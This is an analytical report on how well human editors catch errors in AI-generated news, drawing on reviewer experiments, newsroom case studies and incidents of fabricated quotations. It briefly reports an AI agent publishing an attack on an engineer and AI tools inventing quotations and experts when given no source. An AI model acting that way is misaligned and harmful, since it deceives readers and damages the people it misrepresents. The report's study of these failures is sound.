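Showing the source beside the output can also help, provided that the screen doesn't show the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tried nine displays on the 280 difficult sentences. Volunteers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and selected quotations. No other display produced a significant gain. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but lowered it below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong. Once the volunteers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and a full display with the verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate than having no help.

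People use sources that are easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 volunteers each saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents a click away on the same screen. Some of the verdicts were wrong, and the volunteers had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They found the documents the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but relied on them less when the AI also explained its verdict. In another experiment, which offered links to outside pages, people opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. A newsroom tool should therefore show the relevant passage of the source, such as council minutes, next to each sentence of a draft, without a green tick to mark the sentence as correct.

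*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI in studies where it explained its answers, which complicates this advice. The two findings can both be true. Explanations from an AI that is usually right help on average, but they do harm when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

#### Time and working habits

Time probably matters too, but none of these trials compared a short deadline with a long one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, provides indirect evidence by linking harder checks with more deference to the AI. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, close to half the time the Quartz reporter had for an entire story.

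How people approach a task may matter as much as how much time they have. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a chatbot seeded with plausible misinformation for three tasks, including summarising an article. Those who relied on it least read the task carefully first, while the heaviest users often skipped that step and pasted in whole paragraphs. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task first and to rely less on the chatbot.

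#### Warnings

A standing warning that AI can make mistakes does little to stop people deferring to it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them a ChatGPT argument for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning on the screen and 15.3% without one. They were already sceptical, which left little room for the warning to reduce their deference.

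More specific wording can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. University students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer bad suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. But in a later experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

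Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave faulty advice in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. In a newsroom, a false green light could also make an editor less careful, as any automatic check can.

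#### Deciding first and planting errors

Reviewers can also be required to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance. The medical students all decided first, which may explain why they so rarely changed their minds, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first. Their cases were also ambiguous, so keeping their original answer was not necessarily right. An editor could similarly read the minutes and note what the council decided before opening the draft. This would take up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so it suits court reports better than weather summaries.

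Planted errors are mainly a way to measure reviewers, and the trials above don't show whether they also keep people alert. They do show which kinds of error reviewers miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, and an editor using several AI reviewers might have to read many useless objections.

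### From volunteers to an editor on deadline

Unlike a laboratory volunteer, an editor may know the council in the story, can hold the story while she makes calls, and risks her reputation if she publishes a mistake. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did, so tests with crowdworkers may underestimate what professionals can achieve.

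However, having a name on the story is not enough. The student journalists appeared in the videos and still performed lines their editor rejected. They knew she would check their work, which may have made them less careful. A newsroom with several layers of review could have the same problem.

Errors in these experiments were also far more common than a newsroom would tolerate. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, as was half of the advice in the doctors' faulty sets. The theory of automation bias predicts that an editor who finds one serious fault a week will check less carefully than reviewers who see errors this often. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of which conditions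 help reviewers than of the share of errors an editor will catch, which they could overstate or understate.

A competent editor with the recording or document open should catch most of the wrong names, figures and quotations she checks, but probably far fewer omissions. *For the record* also singles out omissions as hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Attribution loss is an omission, so a newsroom that relies on an editor to find it by reading only the draft should expect to miss many cases.

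### The missing experiment

Newsrooms can run randomised experiments, but these may not measure whether reviewers catch AI errors. The registered trial *AI in the Newsroom* randomly assigns readers to articles by journalists, by language models or by both. Its main outcomes are clicks and reading time, which could be high even for a story that has lost an attribution.

A newsroom can test a reviewer by planting errors in the drafts they check. In a trial, researchers would do the same with many editors on ordinary shifts. The planted errors would include wrong figures, altered quotations, lost attributions and missing facts. Some of the drafts would come from reporters, to show whether editors treat AI's work differently. The researchers would randomize whether an editor saw the source beside the draft and whether an automatic check had already passed the draft. They would record how long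 editors took and any errors they introduced, and a separate team would go slowly through a sample of the finished articles to find errors that nobody had planted.

The trial would be large but feasible. Distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 75% takes about 150 planted faults under each of the two arrangements. If thirty editors each encountered one planted fault a week, the trial would reach those 300 faults in ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because some editors are consistently better than others, and comparing kinds of fault would require more faults of each kind. The researchers should repeat the trial six months later with the same editors and whatever model the newsroom is using by then.

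## What observation of working newsrooms shows

Newsrooms that use AI every day have some idea how often they must correct it, even if they have never tested their editors with planted errors. Few publish figures, and those figures are mostly estimates. When Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs to have a person check AI output, none had measured it.

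### Quick checks at two Norwegian papers

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each one. A second model checks these suggestions before a journalist reviews them, and in some newsrooms an editor checks them too. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts.

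The second model's one-in-six rejection rate may differ from the error rate, because the model may have rejected good suggestions and passed bad ones. To measure the error rate, someone would have to check a sample of both rejected and passed suggestions. Rejecting poor suggestions automatically takes few resources and saves journalists time, provided that they stay careful with the rest.

The regional daily Bergens Tidende uses AI to write a short version of each finished story, but does not currently let it write the stories themselves. The reporter checks the short version before an editor looks at it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the point the reporter considers most important is missing. Vold told Trattner that hallucinations almost never occur and that the paper has never,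 to its knowledge, published a critical mistake this way.

Vold estimates that a reporter needs from a few seconds to two minutes to check a short version, compared with three to five minutes to write one. At 15 to 20 stories a day, checking instead of writing saves the paper's reporters a total of 15 to 100 minutes a day. The editor's check adds a minute or two per story, but an editor would presumably also read a version written by a reporter. If not, the slowest checks by reporter and editor combined would take longer than the fastest writing.

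These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner says he is not a neutral observer. Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, which also owns VG, are partners in his centre and help fund it. He is also preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, the third organisation he asked. The claim about critical mistakes covers only those that somebody noticed.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common", which seems to contradict Vold. Trattner points out that Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general, while Vold meant summaries of stories that a reporter had just finished. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, and a reporter who knows the story may spot the remaining errors faster. Trattner could not separate the two effects.

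Office workers report much less favourable results. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, in which respondents spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. In another survey, of 1,150 American employees, respondents said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on employees' own accounts of documents longer than a newspaper summary, and the length explains part of the difference. Trattner also notes that the person checking work in an office often did not do it and must first find out what a right answer would look like.

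### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post released an AI podcast feature even though most of its scripts had failed internal tests. The feature, Your Personal Podcast, was introduced in the Post's mobile app in December 2025 and produces an audio briefing for each listener, who picks the topics, length and AI hosts. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported from an internal review that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of staff testing before the release.

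The company told testers to fail any script they were not sure was publishable. This rule raised the failure rate, but the product would probably have looked unsafe even without it. If half of the failed scripts were only doubtful, 34% to 42% of all scripts would still have been clearly unfit to publish. The review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the feature with a label warning of possible errors.

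Staff at the Washington Post found misattributed and invented quotations in its AI-generated podcasts less than 48 hours after their release, according to *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025). The podcasts also sometimes presented a source's words as the newspaper's own position, a form of attribution loss. Karen Pensiero, the newspaper's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". One editor wanted the newspaper to withdraw the tool immediately.

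The Post defended the podcasts as a clearly labelled beta version and said that releasing an unfinished product to users is a normal way to develop software. A senior product manager at a rival told Tani that users often ask for personalised products, so there was some reason to try. The Post's argument works better for an awkward menu than for an invented quotation, because listeners can't tell by ear which quotation is false, and a general warning doesn't help them find it.

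The tests revealed the problem before the release, but testing sample scripts does not replace reviewing each briefing before a listener hears it. One Post employee told Tani that the lack of human oversight was a serious concern, although journalists there already used language models for transcription and research.

### Automation with little or no review

The best precedent for publishing without review is the Associated Press's automated reports on company results. In 2014, the agency began producing them by filling templates with financial data. At first its staff checked every story and reported errors to the software's developer, who adjusted the system. Within months, most of the stories went out without anyone reading them first. The number of companies covered each quarter rose from about 300 to about 3,000, including many that journalists would not have had time to write about.

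A mistake in July 2015 shows the typical weakness of such systems. An automated story said that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, although an investor's holding had roughly doubled in value. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the software compared the old and new prices without adjusting for the split. Each new share was worth 29% of an old share's January price, but an investor now had seven of them, worth about 203% of that price. Adding a rule for splits would prevent the same error in stories about any other company, which is a great advantage of templates over language models.

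*On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung et al., 2025) describes similar projects elsewhere. The Washington Post used templates to report scores and medal counts at the 2016 Olympics, and Guardian Australia later published an automated story on political donations. These systems produced simple text from structured data. Their record is a good argument for automating sports results, but it provides little evidence about software that has to interpret an article.

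#### Bloomberg's summaries

Bloomberg began adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly said that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader tariff action. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. One had wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg removed another because it gave the date of new tariffs without attribution.

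Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that it published thousands of articles a day. Siegler asks in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* why anyone would introduce such a prominent feature if it fails even 1% of the time. That standard may be too strict, since summaries written by hand also contain mistakes, and Bloomberg published no error rate for them.

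The 99% figure is also hard to reconcile with the number of corrections. If Bloomberg published 1,000 summaries each working day and 1% fell short, it would have produced about 500 poor summaries in ten weeks, many times the three dozen corrections the New York Times counted. Journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, so they may have stopped most of the poor ones in time. Other possible explanations are that many poor summaries stayed online uncorrected, most faults were too small to correct, or only some articles had a summary. These explanations have very different implications for readers, but it is not clear from the published figures which are correct.

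#### Rewriting at speed

At Quartz, the speed of publication limits how much checking is possible. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewrites of other outlets' reporting, and Waugh estimates that its main writer, Cris Tolomia, produces around 20,000 words a day. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading these articles once would take nearly an hour and a half. That is possible in a working day, but comparing each article with its sources would take much longer.

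Quartz's error rate is unknown. Rewriting a published article is easier than reporting a new story, but errors are less likely to be discovered because the site gives no email address for Tolomia. A low number of corrections would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy.

The Cologne publisher DuMont has tried a similar approach to local news. In August 2026 the German news agency dpa reported in *Köln* that a reorganisation affecting 57 full-time posts would replace existing structures with AI and digital teams. *„Mogelpackung* (Schneider, 2026) reports that by October "Digital Content Specialists" were using AI to collect local topics and texts for the publisher's regional editions. Schneider examined a Rhein-Sieg-Anzeiger story about a school's programme of learning with horses and found that nearly all the relevant facts were wrong and the photograph showed five chickens. One terrible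 article chosen by a critic doesn't show how common such articles are, but a reporter who had visited the school would hardly have let this one through.

### AI in a Norwegian election

Reisjå and Løvlie followed the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet through Norway's parliamentary election of September 2025. Between January and November they held 13 interviews with nine people. They spoke to the manager responsible for AI in each newsroom before and after the election, and to five journalists who had used AI in their election work. They chose an election because newsrooms are especially careful during one, so mistakes that get through then will probably get through at other times too.

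Reisjå was on leave from NRK and had previously worked at VG. This helped her get access to people and understand their work, though it could also have made her more sympathetic or more critical. Løvlie had no connection to any of the interviewees.

#### Plans that failed

In January the managers expected AI to play a large part in the coverage. TV2, VG and Dagbladet planned chatbots to answer voters' questions about politics. During the American election of 2024, VG's chatbot had already answered about 100,000 questions and TV2's about 70,000. Dagbladet also considered letting voters question AI versions of the party leaders.

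By the end of the summer, all four newsrooms had given up their plans for AI services to help voters choose a party. They could not make the systems accurate enough, and test users showed little interest. VG's manager thought Norway was harder than the United States because 22 parties were standing and readers asked more detailed questions about their own country's politics. VG did launch a general chatbot, HeiVG, which it called a "non-editorial service" because it could not fully vouch for the answers. It attracted too few users, and VG removed it in March 2026.

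NRK and TV2 also wanted AI to check politicians' claims during live debates. NRK first imagined showing the results to viewers, then reduced the plan to an internal tool for presenters, but even that did not work. The main difficulty was choosing what to check. NRK's manager said a debate might contain 300 claims, of which journalists would consider three worth checking. TV2's manager said its system was "simply not good enough for us to use it for anything".

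In another project, NRK had hoped to search large numbers of TikTok videos for misleading stories and foreign influence. But checking 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand was as impractical for staff as watching 10,000 videos, so NRK settled for a simpler analysis of which candidates' videos attracted the most engagement.

Newer models would probably do some of these jobs better, so the failures are poor evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. They do show that the newsrooms, unlike the Washington Post, were willing to drop a public product that performed badly in tests.

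#### Errors in the quizzes

The newsrooms again offered party selection quizzes, in which people answer questions about political issues and see which parties they agree with most. For the first time, journalists used AI extensively to make the quizzes, including to search party programmes, summarise policies and think of questions. The quizzes reached a large share of the electorate. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

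TV2 gave the job to a student intern who had political experience but none in political journalism. She used an internal tool based on the party programmes and Google's NotebookLM, which she preferred because it gave clear references. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not consistently when it looked right. The quiz ended up with four or five errors, which she attributed to her own inadequate checking or to problems of definition. She said she would rather have done the work by hand if she had had time.

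One of the AI's questions included the term "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use in their arguments. The intern did not realise the term was politically loaded until she sent the quiz round for comments and an economics journalist pointed it out. She then removed it. Recognising the problem required knowledge of the tax debate. Comparing the question with a party programme might not have revealed it, because the term might well appear there.

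The Dagbladet journalist put the same questions to two AI systems and checked the facts himself where their answers differed. This is a sensible check, but it misses any error that both systems make. Colleagues then checked his quiz, and he did not know whether they had used AI. A newsroom could therefore believe that a person had independently checked a text when the colleague had only asked the same software again.

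NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, ended up using AI the least. NRK had added parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to speed up the work. He then found errors in the AI's answers, some of them serious. Correcting them took longer than doing the job himself, which left him with "an insane amount of work" on the larger quiz.

At Bergens Tidende, by contrast, checking was faster than writing because the reporter compared a few sentences with a story she had just finished. AI saves less time when checking an answer means working it out again. To check a party's position on a tax, the NRK journalist had to find the right passages in the party's programme and interpret them, which was most of the original task.

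#### The Catch-22

Reisjå and Løvlie describe a Catch-22 in which AI may erode the expertise that newsrooms need to supervise it. They say the economics journalist's intervention depended on her having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting her judgment, and the newsroom employing someone with her knowledge. If managers use AI to produce more with fewer people, newsrooms will have less time for such reading and fewer experienced colleagues to do it.

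The study gives good evidence for part of this argument. TV2 gave important work to someone with little relevant experience, apparently because managers expected AI to make it easier. But the study does not show that any journalist lost a skill, which ten months of interviews could hardly establish. There is also no count of errors in earlier quizzes made by hand, so the four or five errors at TV2 do not prove that AI made the quiz worse, and an intern working without AI might have made more.

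Less openness about AI could also make review harder. At the start of the study, all four newsrooms required clear labels on content made with AI's help. Dagbladet later dropped its labels because AI was involved in so much of the writing, and VG loosened its rule. None of the quizzes had a label. The labels were meant for readers rather than colleagues, but journalists in these newsrooms also knew little about how their colleagues used AI.

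### The Dutch case for controlled change

Dodds and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in the Netherlands. They interviewed 13 editors, journalists and managers from organisations including the broadcaster NOS, the news agency ANP and the newspaper NRC. They describe "controlled change", in which journalists decide deliberately how to use AI and supervise it to protect their professional authority.

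Observation of the newsrooms showed three ways in which they kept control of AI. Editors and journalists wrote guidelines and expected to revise them; one editor called his newsroom's guidelines "a living document". Staff also tried out AI together in small groups, for example by writing prompts or listing tasks they would like it to do. Finally, they discussed what it did badly. An editor-in-chief said that accuracy came before speed, and a technology journalist warned against letting a model summarise a 30-page document, because the reading and thinking were his job.

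Reisjå and Løvlie dispute the conclusion that such measures ensure that AI only supplements human expertise. The Norwegian newsrooms also had guidelines, training and a rule that a person must approve AI content, yet TV2 used AI partly in place of an experienced journalist. Reisjå and Løvlie accept that the newsrooms showed some features of controlled change, especially in abandoning the chatbots.

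The timing probably explains much of the disagreement. The Dutch interviews ran from May to August 2023, within nine months of ChatGPT's release, when many newsrooms were still deciding what to do with it. People planning to use a tool can easily promise to supervise it. In Norway, too, managers described careful supervision in January 2025, and the errors emerged only when the researchers asked the people who had made the quizzes. The Dutch study did not check the journalists' accounts against finished work.

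The Dutch findings are still more than empty promises. The Norwegian newsrooms did stop several projects that performed badly, although this cost them some money and hurt their pride. Their control seems to have worked best when a product needed a formal decision to launch. An intern who accepts a plausible answer from a chatbot makes no such decision, and nobody meets to discuss whether the answer is good enough. Neither study included observation of journalists at work, so both may have missed small uses that nobody thought to mention.

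### Errors in American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled about 5% of the articles AI-generated and another 4% a mixture of human and AI writing. Unlike interviews, this method doesn't depend on what journalists notice and are willing to admit.

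To compare accuracy, they checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination, their word for a factual error by either AI or a person, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the others. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 32% to 51% for the AI-labelled articles and from 2% to 11% for the others, so chance does not explain the difference.

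Some of the errors were serious. The LA Sentinel reported that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, when the figure was 19%. The Santa Fe Reporter gave the expiry year of a government programme as 2030 instead of 2027. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News story about a county board did not match the meeting transcript, although many resembled something in it.

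The Advocate-Messenger, a small local newspaper, published an article about its own history that said the paper was printed five days a week, when it was printed only twice a week. Anyone who worked there could have corrected this from memory, so it seems likely that nobody on the staff had read the sentence carefully.

#### What the detector's labels do

The comparison groups articles by label, and the labels do not show who wrote an article or how. False alarms should be a minor problem, because an independent study put Pangram's false-alarm rate at 0.08%. At that rate, about 140 of the nearly 10,000 articles labelled AI-generated would be human work. However, a second detector, GPTZero, classed 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated as human. If some of these were written by humans, and human articles contain fewer errors, the true rate for AI articles would be higher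 than 41%.

A bigger problem is that the detector classifies articles by the style of the final text. If a reporter thoroughly checks and rewrites an AI first draft, Pangram may label the article mixed or human, but it will probably still label the article AI-generated if she publishes the draft almost unchanged. Lightly edited articles are therefore probably overrepresented in the AI-generated group. Russell and colleagues left the mixed articles, which made up 43% of all articles with detected AI use, out of the accuracy check. The 41% is best read as a rate for articles that still look like AI writing when published, and it may greatly overstate the rate for careful AI-assisted journalism.

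Light editing doesn't mean that nobody checked an article, since an editor can verify every fact in an AI draft and leave its style unchanged. Readers can't tell from the text whether this happened, and few of the newspapers explain their practices. In a separate sample of 200 articles with detected AI use, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it. The study therefore cannot compare reviewed articles with unreviewed ones.

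#### What the choice of articles does

AI use was also concentrated in certain newspapers and subjects. At papers with a circulation below 100,000, 9.3% of articles had some detected AI use, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. A few of the smaller papers relied on AI very heavily, which raised the average well above the figure for a typical small paper. One site, the Argonaut, appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. AI use was more common in stories about weather, technology and health than in stories about crime or war.

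If the two groups of 100 reflected these patterns, the study partly compared understaffed newspapers with better-staffed ones. A small paper with two reporters and no copy editor would probably publish more mistakes than a large one even without AI. A fairer comparison would match each AI-labelled article with a human-written one from the same paper on the same subject, and hide the labels from the checkers. Russell and colleagues do not mention doing either in their account of the check.

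The kind of facts in an article could also affect the count. The share of women on Medicaid is much easier to check than what a resident told a reporter. Russell and colleagues noticed that, in a small set of reporters who had adopted AI, human-written articles named more specific people and places. If articles labelled human contained more facts that outsiders could not verify, the check would have missed more of their errors.

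Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which sells the detector and benefits from concern about undisclosed AI writing, but they published links to the articles so others can repeat the check. The gap between the AI and human error rates is so large that differences between newspapers probably don't explain all of it. If they did, 36 of the 41 faulty AI articles would have contained an error anyway. How much of the gap AI caused is unknown, but the study is good evidence that many articles with obvious signs of AI writing reach readers with errors that a check against public sources would catch.

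### Why the rates differ so widely

The figures in this table run from 1% to 84%, and most of them measure different things.

| Newsroom or study | AI's task | What counted as a failure | Who judged it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Summary of an article | Falling short of the company's standards | Bloomberg | 1% |
| Bergens Tidende, 2026 | Short version of a finished story | Needing any fix | An editor's estimate | about 10% |
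| VG and other newsrooms, 2026 | Headline, search terms and other details | Rejection by a second model | Software | about 17% |
| Russell and colleagues, 2025 | Published article labelled AI-generated | At least one factual error | Researchers | 41% |
| Washington Post, 2025 | Personalised podcast script | Being unpublishable or doubtful | Staff testers | 68–84% |

Length alone could produce much of the difference, because a longer text contains more claims that could be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that each claim the software makes has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A summary with three claims would contain an error about 6% of the time, an article with 25 claims about 40% of the time, and a podcast script with 50 claims about 64% of the time. Real errors often come in clusters, so the difference would usually be smaller.

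The risk of error also depends on the source material and what the software has to do with it. Bergens Tidende's software shortens one finished article that a reporter has already checked. The Post's software had to turn the paper's reporting into a conversation between AI hosts, which gave it more opportunities to add a comment or drop an attribution. A newsroom cannot assume that software that summarises well will also write good scripts, even if both products use the same model.

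A strict definition of failure raises the reported rate, and a loose one lowers it. Vold counted clumsy grammar, so his paper's rate of factual errors should be well below one in ten. Russell and colleagues ignored clumsy grammar. The Post's testers marked doubtful scripts as failures, while Bloomberg did not explain what its standards required. The European broadcasters' figure of 45% for AI assistants also included poor sourcing.

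The figures also come from different stages of the process. Those from VG, Bergens Tidende and the Post's tests describe AI output before anyone has corrected it, so they roughly correspond to *e*, the share of faulty drafts, if minor problems count as faults. Russell and colleagues counted errors in published articles, after any review, so their figure corresponds to *e*(1 − *c*) + *h*, the faults that reviewers missed plus any they introduced. Bloomberg's 1% could belong to either group. Subtracting one newsroom's rate from another's therefore does not give an estimate of *c*, the share of faults that reviewers catch.

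Who checks AI output affects how many errors are published and how many are recorded. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter who wrote the story knows at once whether its summary has missed the point. TV2's intern had to judge answers about policies she did not know well, so she questioned only those that looked wrong. The first person to check one of the Post's podcast briefings could be the listener, who had probably chosen to listen instead of reading the articles.

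A newsroom that wants to use another newsroom's results should therefore compare the people who check the summaries as well as the software. A local paper might buy the system that Bergens Tidende uses and have one editor approve summaries of stories from five towns. She would have to read each story before she could judge its summary, which could take several minutes, while Vold's reporters need seconds. If her managers allowed her only seconds, she would catch clumsy grammar but miss many errors that a reporter who had been there would recognise.

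## Published failures and the checks that missed them

When readers spot a false quotation or an invented book in a newspaper, the editors usually have to explain how it got there. Their accounts are often brief and a little defensive, but they identify the failed check, which an error rate can't do. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), from the trade paper Press Gazette, had collected just over 30 such cases by October 2026. These cases need different remedies. For example, comparing a summary with its source would catch a false quotation but not a nonexistent author.

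### Summaries that became quotations

In April 2026 the New York Times published a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservatives, that he had not said. It began, "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," and called on members of parliament who had defected to the governing Liberals to resign that night and stand in by-elections. The newspaper's Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. According to the newspaper's statement, quoted in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. The lines she used were a summary of his comments.

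The false quotation also misstates Poilievre's position. In the speech that the article now quotes, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties, which is different from demanding that anyone resign at once.

The New York Times requires editors to review work that involves generative AI. But the fabricated quotation in this article, attributed to Pierre Poilievre, would have looked plausible to an editor. To catch the error, someone had to play the video, and apparently nobody did. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation also ran on page A7 of the print edition. In an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026), the newspaper wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

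The paper does not appear to have announced a change of procedure. Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* reproduces an email the paper's standards editor sent to freelancers after the incident, telling them not to submit anything AI had generated or modified. The editor called it a periodic reminder, so it may have been unrelated to the Poilievre incident. The bureau chief is also on staff, while the email's policy is for freelancers.

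In February 2026 Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, was writing about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had blogged about an AI agent that published an attack on him. Edwards tried to extract exact quotations from the post with an experimental tool. It refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words got into his notes, and he used it as a quotation without checking it against the post. Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep.

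The site already banned AI-generated material except in labelled demonstrations. Edwards believed he had followed this rule because people had written the whole article, but Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, considered it broken. Edwards said the colleague who shared his byline had played no part in the error, so the shared byline did not mean that both had checked the quotations.

Ars Technica withdrew the article two days after publication and fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. It also changed its rules so that reporters may no longer use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. The new rule directly addresses what went wrong, but it also excludes tools that find the right passage and copy it accurately.

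In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske wanted AI to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the article was missing from the input. The tool produced experts and quotations anyway. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that the paper requires a journalist to process whatever an AI tool returns, and that this had not happened. A simple technical safeguard would also have helped. A newsroom's summariser could stop with an error message when it has no source document, as ordinary software does when a file is missing.

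Peter Vandermeersch published false quotations despite his experience as editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports for a newsletter on journalism that he wrote for the publisher Mediahuis. NRC found false quotations in 15 of his 53 pieces, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Vandermeersch said he had trusted the summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects this explanation in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), saying there was nothing to paraphrase. Neither she nor Menno van den Bos, the journalist who investigated the newsletter, could find the quoted words anywhere.

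Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. In The Irish Times (2026), Fintan O'Toole described him as a man who knows almost everything about journalism. CJR reads O'Toole's column as arguing that AI cannot be used responsibly in this kind of work. That conclusion seems too strong, because opening the original report and searching for the sentence would have exposed a false quotation in a minute or two. The case is better evidence that a very experienced editor can repeatedly skip this check.

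Repeated editing may not catch such errors either. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still came out with 26 quotations that did not hold up. He and his editors caught crude errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read cleanly. He is defending his own book, but his account is plausible because editors query what looks odd. Rosenbaum also says that AI altered some quotations during the editing. If so, a quotation could become false after it was checked, so the last check has to come after the last use of AI.

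AI tools can also insert other people's writing into a draft. A freelance reviewer for the New York Times used an AI tool on his draft, and it added material from the Guardian's review of the same novel. Neither he nor his editors noticed. The Times has stopped working with him.

Software can catch false quotations more easily than most other AI errors if it has the source. It can search the source for each passage in quotation marks and flag any it cannot find. This would probably have worked at Ars Technica, where the source was a public blog post, and at Berlingske, where it would have flagged every quotation. Checking Poilievre's speech would first have required a reliable transcript. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* describes a New York Times session in which two speakers recommended building such safeguards into the tool itself, so that an unsupported claim cannot be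 published looking like a verified one. Searching for quotations would still miss attribution loss, which leaves no quotation marks to check.

### Review that nobody did

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included invented books attributed to real authors. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies newspapers with ready-made content. King Features prohibited AI content, and Buscaglia did not disclose that he had used it. The Sun-Times published the section without telling readers that it came from a supplier. It also did no editorial review, so it relied fully on an AI system without knowing that one was involved.

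King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The Sun-Times removed the section from its digital edition and decided that licensed content must meet the newspaper's own editorial standards and carry a label. The newspaper's change is likely to do more good, because it also guards against careless work by other freelancers. A quick search of any bookshop's website would have shown that some of the titles did not exist.

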